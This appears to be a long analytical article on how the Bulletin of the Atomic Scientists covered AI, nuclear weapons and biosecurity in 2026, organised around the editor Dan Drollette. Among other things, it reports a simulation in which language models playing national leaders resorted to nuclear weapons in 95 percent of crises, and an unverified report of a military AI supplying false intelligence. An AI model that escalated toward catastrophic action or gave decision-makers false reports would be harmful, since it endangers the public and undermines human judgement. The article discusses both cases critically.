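- Biologists assess the risks of experiments on lethal pathogens beforehand. AI companies could test advanced models in secure facilities before release.

They did keep one lesson from the nuclear age. The United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, coded locks that stop unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Jason Matheny, a former American security official, has argued for finding a similar safety technology for AI, one that a country would want its rivals to have too.

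The plan's weakness is enforcement. A government that runs fake accounts with AI can deny it, whereas satellites can count missile silos and a captain can see how close another ship is. The Biological Weapons Convention, Klyman and Piliero's own example from biology, has the same weakness because it has no agency to carry out inspections or enforce it.

Other critics object to the nuclear analogy for different reasons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear model raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for each sector. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a Stanford security centre, argues that equating AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. Its title suggests that a closer match is nuclear winter, the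 long cooling that might follow a nuclear war.

Most of these objections concern how to control AI, and only the last concerns the kind of harm it might do. None of them shows that AI is less dangerous than nuclear weapons. The signatories of the 2023 warning compared the two only as priorities, and someone can agree with them and still think a nuclear-style treaty for AI would fail.

### One clock for several dangers

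An old complaint about the Clock is that extra subjects dilute its warning about nuclear war. AI makes that complaint harder to dismiss. A nuclear war could begin and end within hours, climate damage builds up over decades, and experts disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's existence at all.

People already misread the Clock. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* attributes the move to 85 seconds to the fear of AI in nuclear decision-making. The board raised that fear, but it wrote more about wars involving nuclear-armed states, the arms race, the climate and biology. People who see only the number in a headline are even more likely to misread it than a specialist publication is.

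The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* instead charges that a measure nuclear scientists once maintained has become an advocacy project that treats the United States as the main source of instability. The board does take political positions. In 2026 it asked Congress to "repudiate President Trump's war on renewable energy". But it named Russia and China alongside the United States in its opening complaint, and the Clock was never a scientific measurement.

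The Bulletin's reply is that the Clock exists "to start a global conversation" about existential threats, as Daniel Holz, the physicist who chairs the board, said in 2025. The board has also given a reason for treating the threats together, writing in 2024 that they are dangerous both singly "and as they interact". That reason fits AI well, since most of the AI dangers in the statements arise through nuclear weapons, pathogens or public debate. But it is a better reason for covering the threats in one statement than for combining them into a single Clock time.

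### Drollette in these years

Drollette's known articles from this period are about subjects other than AI. In 2023 he published a Manhattan Project physicist's memories of Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. At the end of that year, Goudarzi wrote in a newsletter that AI had taken up "a generous amount of real estate" in the Bulletin. In the same newsletter (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Drollette chose the year's six best magazine articles. He first mentioned "broken arrows" (accidents with nuclear weapons), the Museum of Failure, and a group of emergency responders called NEST. Drollette wrote none of the twelve articles from around the 2024 American election that the Bulletin lists under AI.

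He also wrote an undated analysis tagged "demagogue", which the Bulletin filed under biosecurity, climate change, nuclear energy and nuclear weapons, but not under disruptive technologies. An entry by him with the same subjects is tagged "encode justice", the name of a youth group that campaigns on AI, so he may have mentioned the group's work. He has no known article on AI's place in the Doomsday Clock.

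## AI, nuclear weapons and biology in the Bulletin during 2026

In July 2026 the Bulletin published a magazine issue on disaster films. Drollette wrote the introduction, "Doomsday and the movies", and mentioned preparing the issue as an editor. He wanted to know whether such films had brought ethical concerns to light, made the public more aware of the dangers or inspired people to act. He was also curious whether science fiction from a couple of decades ago had been right about the 2020s.

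The contents page, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *July 2026* (2026), lists AI among the subjects, along with nuclear risk, climate change and biological threats. In the introduction, Drollette mentions AI once, as one of several newer threats that film-makers had tried to keep up with. None of the four essays he describes is about AI. The Bulletin also held an online discussion of doomsday films on 29 July. The films named in its announcement, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *End Credits* (2026), included *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people captive in a simulated world.

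### Do doomsday films change anything?

Three of the four essays are about nuclear war. Dan Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, wrote about *Threads*, a 1980s British film that may have been the first full-length film to show a nuclear winter. It follows the survivors over generations as social order and even language decay. In a subplot, city officials are trapped in a bunker with an emergency plan that has nothing to do with the disaster above them. Sociologists call such plans "fantasy documents". Drollette had thought *Threads* was obscure, but experts on nuclear risk kept mentioning it to him while he was preparing the issue.

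Rebecca Fons, a film curator, told the story of *The War Game*, a 47-minute film that the BBC withdrew as too horrifying to broadcast. Admirers rediscovered it years later. Helen Caldicott, a veteran campaigner against nuclear weapons, said that books and films such as *On the Beach* (1959) had inspired her. In 1982 the film-maker Terre Nash recorded one of Caldicott's speeches for *If You Love This Planet*. The Reagan administration labelled the film foreign propaganda, which brought it a lot of publicity. It won an Oscar, and Nash thanked the Justice Department for helping to promote it.

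Caldicott's essay is the best evidence here that a film can move somebody to act, but she is one person and an exceptional one. The experts' interest in *Threads* shows only that it stayed with people who work on nuclear risk. Drollette also set out to include films that few people noticed at first and that became famous later. This makes the issue more interesting, but it is a poor way to judge how often films have any effect, because most films that go unnoticed at first never become famous.

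A film can also frighten people without changing their politics. In an earlier Bulletin essay, Williams (2018) quoted President Reagan's diary entry about *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war. The film left Reagan "greatly depressed", and he concluded that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and prevent a nuclear war. Campaigners who saw it wanted fewer weapons, and other viewers felt helpless.

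In December 2025, a newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) carried a critique of Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite*, a recent Netflix film about nuclear war. The critic thought the film got some things "radically right" but many details wrong, and that these errors would affect the lessons viewers took from it.

The fourth essay is the closest to Drollette's 2022 work on surveillance. David Kirby, a former geneticist, wrote about the film *Gattaca* (1997), set in a society that decides people's prospects from their genes within seconds of birth. That society mistakes a probability for a certainty, as officials can when they act on a computer's rating of a person.

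### How AI might help to start a nuclear war

The psychologist Paul Slovic, who studies how people judge risk, wrote the Bulletin's main 2026 article on AI and nuclear weapons with Herbert Lin, a cyber policy specialist who has served on the Science and Security Board. The web page's metadata lists François Diaz-Maurin, rather than Drollette, as the editor.

Slovic and Lin (2026) began *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon had warned that people at the leading companies sincerely believe superintelligence could kill everyone by 2030. Slovic and Lin worried about a more ordinary danger, arguing that AI could bring on a nuclear war without launching a weapon, recommending a strike or meaning any harm. People would still be in charge, but AI would worsen the blind spots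 in their judgement, speed up escalation and give them more information than they could absorb.

The main blind spot is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. A leader may also become so fixed on an immediate goal, such as saving troops, that famine and climatic disruption after a nuclear war seem remote.

Slovic and Lin supported this with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran, which a nuclear strike on a major Iranian city would end sooner, with no more American troops killed. The strike was supported by 31.6 percent of those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 percent of those told it would kill 2 million.

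The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using a nuclear weapon at all rose to 40 percent, as the smaller strike looked moderate by comparison.

The near-equal support in the first part doesn't prove numbing by itself, because some people oppose any nuclear strike and others would support one almost regardless of the death toll. The second part is more worrying, since adding a worse option made a terrible one more popular. If software helps draw up a president's list of options, it could influence the choice without recommending anything. Slovic and Lin noted that the Pentagon was already reviewing how to give the president more nuclear options in a crisis.

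The experiment involved no AI, and its participants were members of the public answering a survey, not officials in a crisis. But it shows that accurate information isn't enough, because the participants had explicit casualty figures and still made these choices.

**Escalation.** Slovic and Lin asked readers to imagine an exercise in which AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving. The official who receives the report is unsure what the movement means and worries that the other side is preparing something. If that official puts forces on alert, the other side may detect the alert and draw an equally gloomy conclusion. Faster reports leave both sides less time to find out what is happening.

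Mecklin described a similar spiral that didn't involve AI in a June 2026 Salon interview, *Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever. We can change that*. He thought a deliberate surprise attack by a major power was less likely than a false alarm that led to a mistaken response and then a response to that.

A real case may have occurred in September 2026. Slovic and Lin cited a CNN report that apparently concerned false intelligence from a US military AI system about a Chinese ship. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, accused the technology industry of ignoring a real danger while inventing others. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender made a similar argument in the *Guardian*. But nobody had independently verified the incident, according to Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026). The reported incident is a reason to investigate, but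 not yet good evidence of how close the two countries came to war.

A better-known study is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers at King's College London had language models play national leaders in simulated crises, and the models turned to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, found a flaw in the design. The simulation's random accidents could only make a player's move more aggressive. The models also made the decisions themselves, whereas Slovic and Lin wrote about human leaders. Peter W. Singer wrote in AI Frontiers that fear of AI launching nuclear weapons had drawn attention away from more realistic threats.

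Warnings, images, reports and interpretations can now arrive faster than anyone can digest them, and some will be false or ambiguous. AI can also sort this material, but using it that way brings back the board's worry about relying too heavily on such software. In *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War*, Al-Sibai reported that specialists in nuclear deterrence fear this dependence could grow until leaders would launch nuclear weapons on the software's instructions.

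Slovic and Lin make a convincing case that AI could contribute to leaders misjudging a nuclear crisis, but it is much less clear how much it adds to the danger. People misjudged crises long before AI existed, and they have also prevented disasters. In September 1983 a Soviet computer system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits his instinct more than any formal procedure, and calls it "anyone's guess" whether an AI system would have been as prudent. Petrov had one suspicious warning to doubt, but an officer today might have a dozen, several of them produced by software from the same bad data, and would find it harder to trust an instinct.

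Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argued that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. For example, an enemy might be less tempted to attack if it believed that retaliation was automatic. Automatic retaliation could therefore prevent a deliberate war, but it would make a false alarm more dangerous.

Slovic and Lin wanted institutional guardrails that protect leaders from their worst impulses even when AI adds to the pressure to act. Officials usually promise something narrower. The Pentagon insists that humans will always take part in launch decisions, according to Vice's *Could AI trigger a nuclear war*. The Pentagon's directive on AI in weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but senior officials can waive the requirement, and the directive doesn't yet cover nuclear weapons.

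In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear strike. Requiring a second person's consent would do more to stop a bad decision than such a promise would. It would be worth considering even if the armed forces used no AI.

### The Nobel laureates' declaration in Rome

In July 2026, Nobel laureates, other scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. On 16 July, more than a dozen of the laureates signed the Rome Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons at Rome's Capitol. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) reported on the meeting for the Bulletin the next day in *AI for peace*.

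The assembly warned that the "AI-nuke nexus" was rapidly eroding human control over decisions that humanity's survival depends on. It urged world leaders to halt the AI and nuclear arms races and called on the public to mobilise before people lost control entirely.

Mecklin agreed with much of this. He had told Salon a month earlier that the United States and China were "very stupidly" in an AI arms race that smarter leaders would negotiate an end to. But he had also given a good reason to doubt that the public would mobilise. He said activists had turned climate change into a movement, but the many small anti-nuclear groups had had little influence on voters or politicians. These groups also face far richer opponents, now including technology companies that spend heavily to fend off regulation.

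Mecklin still thought change was possible. In 1991 and 1992, American and Russian leaders took thousands of nuclear weapons out of service without long treaty negotiations. That precedent depended on leaders who wanted to act, and he thought such leaders were missing in 2026. A halt to the AI race would also be much harder to verify than a halt to building warheads.

Presidents Biden and Xi have already made a narrower agreement to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposes extending it to every nuclear-armed state. If a joint statement proves too difficult, each leader could make the promise alone. Chatham House also cautions that peacetime data differ from crisis data, so a system may work well for years and then fail when a leader most needs it. All nine nuclear-armed states could plausibly sign such a pledge, but it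 would not cover the warnings and advice that worried Slovic and Lin.

### Preparing for AI-enabled biological weapons

In September the Bulletin published Steph Guerra's opinion piece *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026). The page's metadata lists Matt Field, who has led the Bulletin's biosecurity coverage, as the piece's editor. Scientists had recently shown that AI can help produce new viruses, and Guerra argued that there was still time to stop anyone from turning this ability into a weapon. Guerra urged governments to build a layered defence before the capability is "undeniably advanced", or before somebody proves that it works by using it.

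With several layers of safeguards, no single one has to be perfect. An attacker might get past the safeguards in an AI model and still fail to buy the necessary genetic material, because the supplier screens its orders. If an attack happened anyway, doctors and public health agencies could contain it. A fast response might also discourage attacks, since an attacker has less to gain from an outbreak that doctors will soon stop.

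The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledges that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens, according to Founding Fuel's *Oppenheimer's Lesson for the Age of AI*.

A sceptic could answer that a new virus is not yet a weapon, and that governments would be preparing for an attack that may never come. Deterrence also has limits. It may work on a government that wants a military advantage, but a terrorist who mainly wants to cause panic could succeed even if doctors quickly contain the outbreak.

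The sceptic's objection applies to some layers more than others. Hospitals, laboratories and medical teams that can respond quickly also help against natural diseases, as in Sierra Leone's Ebola outbreak in 2014, so they are worth paying for even if nobody uses AI to make a weapon. The coronavirus pandemic, which Drollette covered in 2020, showed how much harm being unprepared can do. Restrictions on AI models and biological research need more justification because they hinder science. Guerra's point about timing is still a good one, since conclusive proof may not come until there is an attack.

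### Drollette's other work in 2026

In May the magazine published *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had expired, which left no enforceable limits on nuclear arsenals for the first time since the 1970s. Kroenig and Marine expected China to have 1,500 warheads by 2035 and concluded that agreements between Washington and Moscow alone would no longer be enough.

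The difficulty is getting China to take part. Mecklin told Salon that China had never joined the treaties that limited the US and Russian arsenals. He thought governments could start with smaller steps, notifying one another of certain activities and continuing to observe the old limits.

The only sign of Drollette's involvement in the May article is that the web page's data list him as editor. He may have commissioned the article, edited it or only prepared it for publication, and the listing doesn't show that he agreed with it.

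His part in the November issue is clearer, because he signed the introduction, "Trump, MAGA, DOGE, and the future of climate science". DOGE was the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive. In Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *November 2026* (2026), he asks what the "net effect" of the president's activities has been on efforts to restrain global warming. The question continues an interest he showed in 2020, when he criticised the same president's treatment of the Environmental Protection Agency. Measuring the net effect is difficult because it requires separating the president's decisions from those of American states, companies and other countries, and because cuts to research may do damage that takes years to appear.

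### A new editor in chief

In May 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) announced that Mecklin was stepping down after 12 years as editor in chief. He told Salon that the Bulletin reached roughly 15 or 20 times as many people as when he took over. He also defended the Doomsday Clock against the charge of being a gimmick, asking what else explains existential risk to tens of millions of people. That is a good answer about awareness, but Drollette's question about films also applies to the Clock, because reaching people does not necessarily move them to act.

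Mecklin (2026) invited applications for editorial fellowships in two subjects, biosecurity and disruptive technology, and specifically named AI in the second. The call, *Apply to be a 2026 Bulletin Editorial Fellow*, was one of Mecklin's last known articles for the Bulletin.

Sharon Weinberger became editor in chief that summer. According to Talking Biz News' *Weinberger joins WSJ as national security editor*, she was Washington bureau chief at Yahoo News, executive editor of *Foreign Policy* and a national security editor at The Intercept before joining the *Wall Street Journal*. She has also written about military science and technology for *Nature*, *Wired* and the *New York Times*.

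There is no sign that the change affected Drollette's post. He introduced the November issue under Weinberger, as he had the July issue.
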